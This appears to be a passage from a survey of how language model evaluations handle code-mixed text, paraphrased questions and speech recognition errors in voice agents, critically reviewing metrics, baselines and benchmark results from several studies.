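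### Measuring how much a message mixes

Two numbers commonly describe the amount of switching. In its simplest form, the Code-Mixing Index (CMI) is the percentage of words that don't belong to the message's most frequent language:

CMI = 100 × (1 − words in the most frequent language ÷ all words)

Five of the seven words in the flight request are Hindi, so its index is 100 × (1 − 5/7), or 28.6. A message in one language scores 0, and an even mixture of two languages scores 50.

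The Switch Point Fraction (SPF) measures how often the language changes:

SPF = number of switches ÷ number of boundaries between words

The request switches to English before "flight" and back to Hindi after "cancel". Its seven words have six boundaries between them, so the fraction of boundaries with a switch is 2/6, or 0.33.

Researchers use the name CMI for different quantities. Winata and colleagues add the number of switches to the number of minority-language words before dividing, so the flight request scores (2 + 2)/7, or 0.57. Das and colleagues describe their index as the share of English words that the generator replaced. Readers can't compare values from different studies without checking the formula each study used.

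Both measures also require a language label for every word, and the right label isn't always clear. Hindi speakers use "flight" so often that one could count it as a Hindi word borrowed from English. That would lower the index from 28.6 to 14.3 for the same message. *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (2025) reports that language models have trouble making this distinction too.

Even with perfect labels, the two numbers don't measure whether anyone would write the sentence. "Mujhe tomorrow of udaan radd karni hai" also has five Hindi and two English words and switches twice, so it gets the same scores as the original request. But it sounds wrong, with English "of" where Hindi grammar needs "ki".

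Sterner and Teufel tested this kind of difference systematically. They collected sentences that bilinguals had written or spoken in 11 language pairs. They then translated a word next to a switch between languages, so that the switch moved but the number of switches stayed the same. In one German-English tweet, "maybe etwas leiser singen" ("maybe sing a little more quietly") became "maybe a little leiser singen". Bilinguals who saw both versions picked the original at least 75% of the time in every language pair. Most language pairs had only one judge, but three people judged each German-English example and agreed reasonably well.

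The researchers then checked which version language models assigned a higher probability. Llama 3.1 405B preferred the original in 74.8% of the German-English pairs, and smaller Llama models did so in 63% to 73%. In most language pairs, the models' preferences were strongest when the altered word was a function word, as would be expected under the matrix-language account. For Chinese and English, larger models did no better than small ones.

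Unnatural switching also bothers people in conversation. Spanish speakers who mix languages often say "el spoon", even though the Spanish word for spoon is feminine. "La fork" sounds wrong because it puts a feminine article on a noun that is masculine in Spanish. Geckt and colleagues' participants rated the difficulty of communicating, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 48.6 with a bot that wrote phrases like "la fork" and at 37.3 with one that wrote only Spanish. They found instructions easier to understand from a bot that wrote phrases like "el spoon" than from the all-Spanish bot. Their routes were not significantly less accurate with the "la fork" bot than with the all-Spanish bot, so the harm was mostly to their experience of the task.

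### The choice of baseline

Whether mixing languages lowers accuracy depends on which single-language version is used for comparison. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inserted foreign nouns into English benchmark questions and English nouns into the same questions in other languages. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of reading, knowledge and inference.

| Model | Other language | All English | English with foreign nouns | Other language with English nouns | All in the other language |
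|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Arabic | 57% | 47% | 48% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arabic | 54% | 47% | 45% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | French | 54% | 47% | 45% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | German | 56% | 50% | 52% | 49% |

In every row, accuracy on mixed text lies between accuracy on the two single-language versions. Mistral scores 10 points lower on mixed Arabic and English than on English alone, but 13 points higher on the reverse mixture than on Arabic alone. The most likely explanation is that these small models handle English best, so a question gets easier as more of its words are in English. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, lost 3 to 4 points when foreign nouns replaced English ones.

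Singh's results also suggest that a model's weakness in one of the languages lowers scores more than the mixing does. Llama 3.1 8B gave answers that matched the reference for 86.4% of English questions, 24.2% of Hindi ones and 24.4% of the Hindi-English mixtures. The mixtures came directly from the Hindi set, and mixing made almost no difference to the score. The English set didn't contain all the same questions, so the comparison with English is less exact. The Hindi scores may be too low overall, because the scoring program counts shared words and would reject a correct answer in the wrong language or script. Mistral 7B scored under 1% on both the Hindi questions and the mixtures, too low for a useful comparison.

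Winata and colleagues compared the mixed versions only with English. Across eleven models, the average score on their factual questions fell from 16.9 in English to about 14.6 in the mixed versions. GPT-4.1 fell from 40.1 to 36.8, and GPT-OSS 120B from 28.3 to 22.2. The paper's headline drop of about 11% is relative, and the absolute drop is only about 2 points. Without versions entirely in Korean, Hindi and the other languages, there is no way to tell how much of this drop the mixing caused.

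### Romanised instructions in four Indian languages

Das and colleagues took 100 examples from each of seven English and Indian-language tasks, including maths, sentiment and toxicity detection. They mixed English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil to make three versions of each example, labelled 25%, 50% and 75%. The table gives average accuracy for some of the 19 models they tested.

| Model | English | "25%" | "50%" | "75%" |
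|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 61.2% |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 51.5% | 50.6% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5% | 34.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model from early 2026, lost 7.5 points at the highest level. Sarvam-30B, which its developers trained for Indian languages, lost slightly more. Qwen3-14B scored 29.5% in English, which is oddly low for a model of its size and suggests a problem with the format of its answers, so its gain probably doesn't mean that mixing helped it. Three other models have identical figures in every column, probably because of a reporting error.

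Most of the loss occurred at the lowest level of mixing, and heavier mixing added little, partly because the levels differ less than their labels suggest. Each higher level allows the generator to replace more categories of words, but on average it replaced 25%, 29% and 36% of words at the three levels.

That share also varied greatly between tasks. At the highest level, the generator replaced 15% of the words in the maths problems and 98% of those in the toxicity examples. Das and colleagues treat the models' poor results on toxicity as a sign that safety training in English doesn't carry over to mixed language. They may be right, but the toxicity examples were almost entirely in romanised Indian languages, so they provide little evidence about mixing. The models also had an advantage on the maths problems, which kept most of their English.

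The prompts also included an instruction to answer in the language and script of the input. Claude Opus 4.6 answered mainly in English 36% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B almost always did. But in *OLA*, models tended to choose the non-English language, so an evaluator can't assume that models that reply in the wrong language always favor English. Later tests use requests that mix Hindi and English with agents that have tools, and the outcome depends on the agent's action rather than the language of its reply.

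### Spoken Mandarin and English

Performance drops most when the messages are spoken. For *CS3-Bench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English knowledge questions into Mandarin and kept those that were hard to phrase without an English word, often a foreign name. They used a speech generator to read the questions to seven models that take speech as input and respond in speech.

| Model | English question | Mandarin question with English words |
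|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 80.4% | 52.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 79.8% | 51.4% |
| VocalNet-ML | 77.1% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.8% | 42.0% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 67.7% | 37.9% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 61.6% | 28.2% |
| VITA-Audio-Plus-Vanilla | 49.5% | 37.0% |

The drops range from 12 to 51 points, but they include the effect of moving most of the question from English to Mandarin. The benchmark has no all-Mandarin version to separate that from the effect of mixing the languages. The English words probably still cause much of the drop, because a model can't answer a question if it gets the name in it wrong. *MUSCAT* (2026) found that speech recognisers do much worse on English words embedded in other languages than on speech in general.

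### Natural and generated mixtures

In generated mixed-language questions, the naturalness of the switching has had little effect on accuracy. Winata and colleagues tested four kinds of question with naturalness ratings from 2.99 to 3.88, and average scores ranged only from 14.4 to 14.9. Scores were highest on the least natural kind, which used English grammar. Mohamed and colleagues likewise found that replacing a fifth of the words in English questions at random reduced accuracy about as much as replacing nouns according to grammatical rules. A crude generator may therefore be good enough for a rough estimate of how well a model answers mixed-language questions.

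Generated conversations can mix languages about as much as human ones and still seem less natural. Farhansyah and colleagues had GPT-4o write dialogues on the same topics as their participants. For two speakers, the generated dialogues had an average CMI of 0.54 and an SPF of 0.31, almost the same as the human ones (0.53 and 0.31). Yet readers rated the human dialogues 2.73 out of 3 for naturalness and the generated ones 2.18. The people varied the length of their messages more, sent several in a row and answered points from earlier in the chat, while GPT-4o's speakers mostly took turns. The readers often disagreed with each other, and they rated human and generated Indonesian-English dialogues almost the same (2.72 against 2.69).

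Models' scores on the human conversations varied widely. Gemma 2 9B correctly answered 91.5% of the answerable questions about the Sundanese-Indonesian-English chats, but only 9.1% of those about the Indonesian-English chats. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. The Sundanese chats also had the most switching, so heavier mixing can't explain the difference. The questions differed for each language combination and often required local knowledge, and one of the options was "No correct answer", which models may have chosen too readily. There was no single-language version for comparison, so the scores don't show whether mixing languages made the questions harder.

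The human-written dialogues in *CS-Sum* have English originals, but Suresh and colleagues compared their results only with published scores for other models on English dialogues. They also found that summaries with serious mistakes could get high automatic scores. One summary by Gemma 2 9B scored 0.90 out of 1 for similarity to the human summary, although it misidentified who had confirmed a conference's location and made up speakers' opinions.

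None of these studies gave models the same questions in both human-written and generated mixtures. Lin and colleagues made that comparison for African American English and found that most models lost more accuracy on the human-written versions. The small differences between generators therefore don't show that real bilingual users would get the same results.

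## Rephrasing a message without changing its meaning

Two customers who both write standard English without typos can still word the same request very differently. Evaluators usually have a language model write such paraphrases, and they can control what kind of change it makes:

| Kind of change | Message |
|---|---|
| Word substitution | I'd like to send back the water bottle from order W2890441. Please credit it to my credit card. |
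| Changed syntax | It's the water bottle from order W2890441 that I'd like to return. My credit card is where the refund should go. |
| Changed register (formal) | I wish to return the water bottle from order W2890441 and request a refund to my credit card. |
| Free rewriting | Can you take back the water bottle in order W2890441 and put the money on my credit card? |

Free rewriting is the easiest method to request, since the instruction is just to reword the text and keep its meaning. But the rewriting model chooses what to change, so evaluators can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a new word, a new sentence structure or a different tone.

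### Rewordings that change the task

A fluent paraphrase can change a question's meaning. For example, a model might reword "Which of these US presidents served two terms?" as "Which of these men held office as US president?" If the options are Gerald Ford, Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, the only correct answer to the original question is Reagan. Without "two terms", all four options are correct, but the scoring program still accepts only Reagan.

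The water bottle request could go wrong in the same way. "Please refund order W2890441 to my credit card" keeps the order number and the payment method, so a program that checks only those values would accept it. But the customer now seems to want a refund for everything in the order.

One common check is a similarity score. A model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with related meanings, and a program compares the two lists. This catches paraphrases that change the subject, but it is less reliable when a paraphrase omits one detail, because the two sentences are still about the same thing.

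An entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, is better suited to finding lost details, as long as evaluators run it in both directions. Suppose "Reagan served two terms as president" is rephrased as "Reagan held office as president." The paraphrase follows from the original, but the original doesn't follow from the paraphrase, because the paraphrase leaves out the number of terms.

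People can catch both kinds of error, but they work slowly and don't always agree.

### AUGMENT

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed AUGMENT, which replaces free rewriting with five specific kinds of paraphrase. For each kind, they gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 a rule, examples and a list of prohibited changes. When changing prepositions, for instance, the models were not allowed to replace any other word with a synonym. Each model wrote up to five candidates per sentence and put its best one first.

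The researchers wanted these changes to reflect how users vary their language. Privacy restrictions make records of real users hard to obtain, so the researchers relied on linguistic studies of paraphrase, formality and African American English (AAE). Using these studies makes the changes more systematic than free rewriting, but it isn't evidence of how often chatbot users make them.

AUGMENT keeps a candidate only if it passes three automatic checks:

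- **Instruction:** The program confirms that the model made the requested kind of change, for example by labelling parts of speech to see whether only prepositions differ.
- **Meaning:** The similarity score must be above 0.75.
- **Realism:** A small language model must find the paraphrase less than 2.5 times as hard to predict as the original, or less than twice as hard for formal style.

The researchers collected human judgements of 4,452 paraphrases to set these thresholds. The table shows how many of each generator's paraphrases people accepted. The last column gives the filter's precision, which is the share of paraphrases people accepted among those that passed the automatic checks.

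| Kind | Example | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Filter precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | "Results of" becomes "results for" | 82.2% | 65.0% | 88.7% |
| Synonyms | "Bought" becomes "acquired" | 76.7% | 62.3% | 66.6% |
| Active or passive voice | "Pat loves Chris" becomes "Chris is loved by Pat" | 33.4% | 38.5% | 42.6% |
| Formal style | "I got" becomes "I have received" | 92.1% | 88.7% | 92.6% |
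| AAE | "They are walking" becomes "they walking" | 71.9% | 75.8% | 82.7% |

Some of the rejected paraphrases differed from the original by a single word. One changed an engineering candidate "for a software company" to one "from a software company", which suggests that the person already works there. Another said that two people had "avoided" a lot of work, where the original said "missed". One judge accepted that change and another rejected it. The automatic checks also passed some clear mistakes, such as "the family for young kids" in place of "the family with young kids".

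The judges agreed well on prepositions and formal style but only slightly better than chance on synonyms, mostly because they disagreed about what sounded natural. None of them had expertise in African American English (AAE), so their approval is weak evidence that an AAE speaker would write the sentences. The realism check also made the AAE filter less accurate. The small language model may have predicted AAE poorly because it was trained on little of it, in which case the check would discard authentic dialect as unnatural.

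When no candidate passed, AUGMENT kept the original sentence. Some of its "paraphrased" questions are therefore unchanged, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

### Opposite effects behind an average

Chataigner and colleagues then tested nine open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used eight subjects from MMLU and all of BBQ, a test of social bias in which each question is about the people in a short scenario. Often the right answer is that the scenario doesn't give enough information to tell.

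Averaged over the five kinds of paraphrase, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ fell by only 0.12% in relative terms. But formal style raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%, and both changes were statistically significant. An evaluator who saw only the average would conclude that wording made no difference. Both effects were still small. From a starting accuracy of 41%, formal style added about 0.8 percentage points and synonyms subtracted about 0.7.

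Averaging over topics can hide larger effects. For Gemma 3 12B, the strongest of the nine, switching between active and passive voice lowered accuracy by 7.3% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. Free rewriting lowered accuracy by 3.5% on the disability questions and raised it by 0.2% on the sexual orientation questions. In one scenario, two people "came into the lawyer's office", one of them in a wheelchair. Asked who had been unable to understand the discussion, the model correctly answered that it couldn't tell. When the scenario instead read "the lawyer's office was entered by two people", the model chose the man in the wheelchair.

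The results on MMLU are much weaker evidence. The largest overall gain was 6%, for Falcon 7B Instruct with synonyms, but that model scored 25% on four-option questions, which is no better than guessing. Only two of the 45 combinations of model and paraphrase type had a significant effect on MMLU, about as many as chance alone would produce, compared with 16 on BBQ.

Free rewriting also covers less variety than expected. When the researchers ran their filters on freely rewritten questions, they found mostly formal style and synonyms, and very few preposition changes. The filters make many mistakes, but this suggests that such a test mainly measures how a model handles a more formal version of the question.

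### Paraphrased benchmarks

Most large tests nevertheless use free rewriting. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, with the answer options unchanged. They then tested 34 models on the original questions and the paraphrases. On average, the models gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

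Models were usually less accurate on paraphrased questions. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. The published scores average about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

Lunardi and colleagues found that rephrasing hardly changed the models' ranking on any of the six benchmarks. *Brittlebench* found more changes in ranking, but Lunardi and colleagues' models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and models that far apart rarely switch ranks.

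The study also shows why consistency is a poor measure on its own. Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, which suggests that they always picked the same option number. A model that does this never changes its answer, so it looks perfectly robust. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, while in larger models consistency and accuracy rose together.

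The main doubt is whether the paraphrases kept the tasks the same. The prompt told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the task is to choose the right ending for an unfinished passage, so GPT-4o mini changed the task if it finished a passage itself.

Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand. Part of their argument that the meaning survived is that models gave more distinct answers with each paraphrase added. But the number of distinct answers cannot fall as wordings are added, so faulty paraphrases would have produced the same pattern.

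Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models scored 6 to 10 points lower on ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard part, when the questions were paraphrased. Each model answered about 300 questions from each part and wrote the paraphrases for the other model.

| Model | Questions | Original | Paraphrased |
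|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |

These losses are probably not due to chance. A 6-point drop on 300 questions means that 18 more answers went from right to wrong after rephrasing than from wrong to right. That difference is significant under McNemar's test unless 85 or more answers changed in either direction.

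It is less certain that the drop came from the new wording rather than a change in meaning. Each question had only one paraphrase, and the program accepted it if it wasn't empty, differed from the original and was at least 60% as long. The faulty question about presidents would pass all three checks. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had added or lost information, so some of the drop may come from questions that no longer had the same answer.

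### Familiar wording as an explanation

Both studies suggest that models score better on the original questions because they have seen them before. Benchmarks are available online, so copies can end up in training data, and a model may memorise an answer together with the exact wording of its question. Rewording the question would then remove an advantage that the model doesn't have with ordinary users' questions. The score on the original wording would therefore be too high, and the score on the paraphrased questions would be a better guide to everyday performance.

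There is little evidence that memorisation explains the lower scores on paraphrased questions. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.33), based on only six benchmarks and not statistically significant. All six came out between 2017 and 2020, before any of the tested models, so every model could have been trained on all of them. Navarro Carranza didn't check whether the ARC questions were in the models' training data. In both studies, faulty paraphrases could also lower scores without memorisation.

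Two tests could better show whether memorisation contributes to the drop in accuracy after paraphrasing. If a model's training data is public, researchers could search it for each benchmark question and compare the drop on the questions they find with the drop on the rest. They could also write new questions of the same style and difficulty, then paraphrase the old and new ones in the same way. Memorisation should make the drop larger on the old questions, while faulty paraphrases should lower accuracy about equally on both sets.

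The most direct test of whether familiar wording helps would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on the original questions and the other on paraphrases, and give both models both versions. If familiarity matters, each model should do better on the wording it was trained on.

### Rewording the answers

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment but varied the wording of the general training text instead of benchmark questions. They trained one small model on English web text and another on the same text after translating it into Spanish and back. They also trained English and Spanish models of three sizes on matching text. Standard scoring showed gaps of more than 2 points between models that should have done about equally well because they had learned from the same information.

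The smallest English model scored 71.6% on ARC-Easy and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%. The scoring method was largely responsible for this gap. It picks the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability, so it can miss a correct answer in unfamiliar wording even if the model has learned the fact. When the two models had to write out their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

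Janeiro and colleagues then reworded only the correct option, using the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability. Accuracy on ARC rose by about 8% for the smallest English model and 14% for the two larger ones. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12% to 13%. The method partly determines the direction of these changes, since an option with several candidate phrasings has an advantage over options with only one, but their size still shows how much a score can depend on the phrasing of the answers.

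The researchers' remedy, ParaEval, gives each option up to six phrasings and uses the most probable one. This reduced the false gaps to less than 1 point.

These results suggest that a benchmark's original wording can lower scores as well as inflate them. If the wording is unfamiliar to a model, the score can understate what the model can answer, so the original version isn't a neutral baseline. The results apply less directly to chat assistants, which write their own answers rather than assigning probabilities to supplied ones.

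### Humanity's First Exam

More recent evidence covers much stronger models and questions they can't have memorised. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google wrote new questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. Its 544 questions come in groups of four, each with an initial question and three close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

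The main score is much stricter, because a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The difference between single-try accuracy and the score that requires 16 correct answers doesn't measure the effect of rewording, because ordinary variation between runs lowers the second score even if wording has no effect. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of the groups. It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few groups.

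One could separate the two effects by comparing 16 tries at a single question with four tries at each of four variants. But this still wouldn't isolate the effect of wording, because some variants change the objects or the layout, which makes them different questions.

The test is also weak evidence of how models read users' messages, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images. It doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general either, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Faisal reports that human raters made mistakes too, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt.

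The results show that models can be inconsistent on questions they have never seen, so memorised wording can't be the only cause of inconsistency. A test made up entirely of new questions can't show whether memorised wording inflates scores on older benchmarks.

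## Speech recognition errors in voice agents

Some voice agents use a design called a cascade. When a customer phones the shop, automatic speech recognition (ASR) software transcribes their speech, a language model reads the transcript and chooses a tool call, and a speech generator reads the reply aloud. The language model never receives the audio, so if the transcript contains the wrong order number, the agent usually has to ask again to get the right one. Other voice agents use a model that takes audio directly instead of a transcript.

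Unlike typos, which depend on the keyboard, recognition errors depend on sound. A typo such as "retrun" usually leaves a non-word that a reader can spot. A recogniser tends to produce real words, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", so a wrong transcript can look normal. Order numbers and email addresses are especially at risk. A caller reading out W2890441 may say "oh" for the zero, and letters such as B, D and E sound alike on a bad line. The surrounding words rarely help, because any other digit or letter would make as much sense.

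### Ways to produce recognition errors

The simplest way to test how a voice agent handles recognition errors is to edit the transcript. Evaluators can choose which word is wrong, but a recogniser might rarely make that mistake. They can also have a speech generator read existing test messages aloud, so that the errors come from real recognition software, though synthetic voices are often clearer than real callers. Recording people gives the most realistic speech, but it takes the most work and often yields few tasks.

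In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used speech generators to convert 313 typed tool-calling tasks into audio, with six synthetic voices. Two experts listened to 300 clips, half of them with added background noise, and judged that 97.7% of the clean clips and 94.3% of the noisy ones kept the original content. Each model attempted the tasks as typed text, as audio, and as a transcript of the audio.

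| Model | Typed text | Audio | Transcript of the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

The scores are out of 100, with partial credit for text arguments close to the correct ones. Speech lowered scores by 1.7 to 5.2 points, and neither way of handling speech was consistently better.

Although these losses are small, many individual results changed. Gemini made exactly the right tool call from text but not from audio in 229 of 1,878 attempts, or 12%. In 57% of those failures, it chose the right tool and fields but filled in a wrong value. In another 26%, it was wrong about whether to use a tool. Some of these failures may be random; Laskar and colleagues did not report how often results changed when a model received the same text twice.

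### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) shows the main weakness of word error rate (WER) with the command "Set the temperature to 22". If the recogniser writes "a" instead of "the", one of five words is wrong and the WER is 20%. If it writes "32" instead of "22", the WER is also 20%, but the room ends up ten degrees too warm.

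Long identifiers make the problem worse, because one wrong character can make a confirmation code useless while barely affecting the WER of the whole call. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) therefore measured separately how often recognisers got names, dates, codes and similar details right. Across seven cascades, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. The cascades also used different language models, so better transcription may not explain all of the correlation.

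*An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models* (Pulikodan, K and colleagues, 2025) proposes the answer error rate as an alternative to word error rate. A language model answers questions about a passage twice, once from the correct transcript and once from the recogniser's version, and another model counts the answers that differ in meaning. On recordings of political speeches, the largest version of the Whisper recogniser had a word error rate of 19%, and the smallest had 44%. Their answer error rates were almost the same, at 43% and 47%. The researchers suggest this may be because all the recognisers tend to get less common words wrong, and language models often fail to correct them. But they didn't measure how often answers differ when the model receives the correct transcript both times, so part of the 43% may not be due to recognition errors.

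### SpeechEvalX

Wang and colleagues built SpeechEvalX to test which recognition errors change an agent's action. They took 594 spoken requests from two public benchmarks. The correct response was a single tool call for 540 of them and no call for the other 54. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, received either the correct transcript or the output of one of three recognisers.

| Transcript | WER | Right tool | Right arguments when the tool was right | Right action overall |
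|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | 91.3% | 89.5% | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 86.9% | 85.1% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 86.1% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 71.9% |

The recognisers' errors lowered accuracy by 7.4 to 10.4 points. The model chose the wrong tool more often and filled in more wrong values.

To compare kinds of error, the researchers edited the correct transcripts of 210 requests, making one edit at a time. They used the same operation, such as substitution, for each kind of word they compared. Every row below covers all 210 requests. An intent cue is a word or phrase that identifies the action the user wants, such as "cancel". The last column gives the loss for a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

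| Edited word | Harmed | Rescued | Loss in points | Loss, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Name of a person, place or product | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Intent cue | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| Other argument value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Other unimportant word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

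The two bottom rows are controls, and their small losses show that merely changing a word wasn't enough to cause the damage in the other rows. Of the 216 harmed pairs, 48% had a wrong argument value, 22% had missing or invalid arguments and 19% had the wrong tool. Most of the rest had a call that was wrongly made or omitted.

The loss for numbers is surprisingly small. An agent that receives "32" has no obvious way to recover the "22" that the user said, so changing a number should make nearly every previously correct call wrong. But if the model's accuracy on these 210 requests was close to its 82% on the full set, about 70% of the correct calls stayed correct after the change. Wang and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps other words in the request sometimes revealed the original value, or the scoring rules accepted some altered values. Either way, the order of the rows is more reliable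 than the exact losses.

The edits also don't reflect how often recognisers make each kind of error. In the recognisers' own output, 48% of errors in negations were followed by a wrong action, compared with 34% for numbers and 9% for function words. But there were only 42 errors in negations, compared with 104 in numbers and 128 in names, so errors in numbers and names were followed by more wrong actions in total. Some transcripts contained several errors, any of which could have caused the wrong action.

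The kind of word also helped to predict which edits would cause a failure. A predictor based on the size of the error, how much it changed the meaning and whether it affected an important word scored 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the kind of word raised the score to 0.78.

All the requests were in English and the speech was synthetic. Both language models are small and date from 2024. A stronger model might correct more errors from context, but context would be little help when the wrong number is as plausible as the right one.

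### Recordings of real speakers

Synthetic speech can make recognisers look much better than they are. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildASR, a benchmark built from recordings of real people speaking English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The researchers also used a speech generator to imitate children's voices reading the same words as the real children in the English recordings. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on the imitations and 21.7% on the real children. The synthetic voices had the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation. People who transcribed samples from the benchmark had an error rate of only 4.7%, so most of the speech was clear enough to understand.

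The table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the seven recognisers that Tay and colleagues tested. For Chinese, they measured errors by character instead of by word.

| Speakers | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| With an accent | 2.2–6.8% | 7.5–62.5% |
| Older adults | 0.2–2.9% | 18.6–52.6% |
| Children | 18.2–29.4% | 23.4–65.1% |

The English and Chinese groups aren't equivalent. For example, the English "older adults" were 50 or over, and the Chinese children were only three to five. But the results suggest that a recogniser that works well for English-speaking adults may not work well for other speakers.

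The effect of poor audio also depended on the kind of speech. Tay and colleagues inserted short stretches of noise between phrases, which left the words intact. The average error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6% in English conversations, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% in English sentences read aloud. Landline-style compression raised the error rate more in read sentences (6.3 percentage points) than in conversations (0.6 points).

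Short replies were hard to recognise even without added noise. On English recordings of fewer than six words, error rates ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%. One wrong word greatly raises the error rate for such a short reply, but voice agents often depend on replies like "stop" or "next". Recognisers also sometimes added unspoken words, especially when the recording was very short or cut off. In one case, "no I can" became "no I can't". An added negation is a small error by word count, but SpeechEvalX suggests that such errors are among the most damaging.

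WildASR tests transcription but not what an agent does next. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 people making 100 requests that required tool calls. The speakers hesitated, restarted sentences and changed their minds, for example asking for a flight to New York and then switching to Boston. GPT-Realtime, which processes audio directly, completed 60% of the tasks, and a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o completed 45%. When speakers corrected themselves, GPT-Realtime completed 59% and the cascade completed 18%.

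Whisper may not have caused the cascade's low score on corrections. Even a perfect transcript would contain both cities, and GPT-4o would still have to choose the second. The benchmark has only about 20 such requests and no fluent versions of them for a paired test, so it can't show how much the corrections themselves lowered performance.

### Names, order numbers and email addresses

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) isolates the problem of misheard identifiers. In each of its 200 main tasks, the agent calls a customer to obtain one missing value and must record it exactly. The simulated customer is unusually helpful, spelling the value accurately when asked and correcting the agent if it reads back the wrong one. An agent that communicated by text passed all 200 tasks.

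Voice agents did far worse. The researchers tested four configurations of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in an ordinary call, a noisy call and a call with interruptions. An agent passed a task only if it recorded the right value in all three. Pass rates ranged from 14% to 41% and depended heavily on the kind of value.

| Value | Right under all three conditions |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
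| Times | 43% |
| Personal names | 30% |
| Codes | 25% |
| Postal addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Invented names | 3% |
| Medications | 2% |

Random variation accounts for some of these failures. One OpenAI configuration, given detailed instructions on how to check values, passed 74.5% to 77% of the tasks in each of three ordinary runs, but it passed only 51.5% of the tasks in all three runs. When the researchers replaced two of those runs with the noisy and interrupted calls, the share of tasks passed in all three fell to 38.5%.

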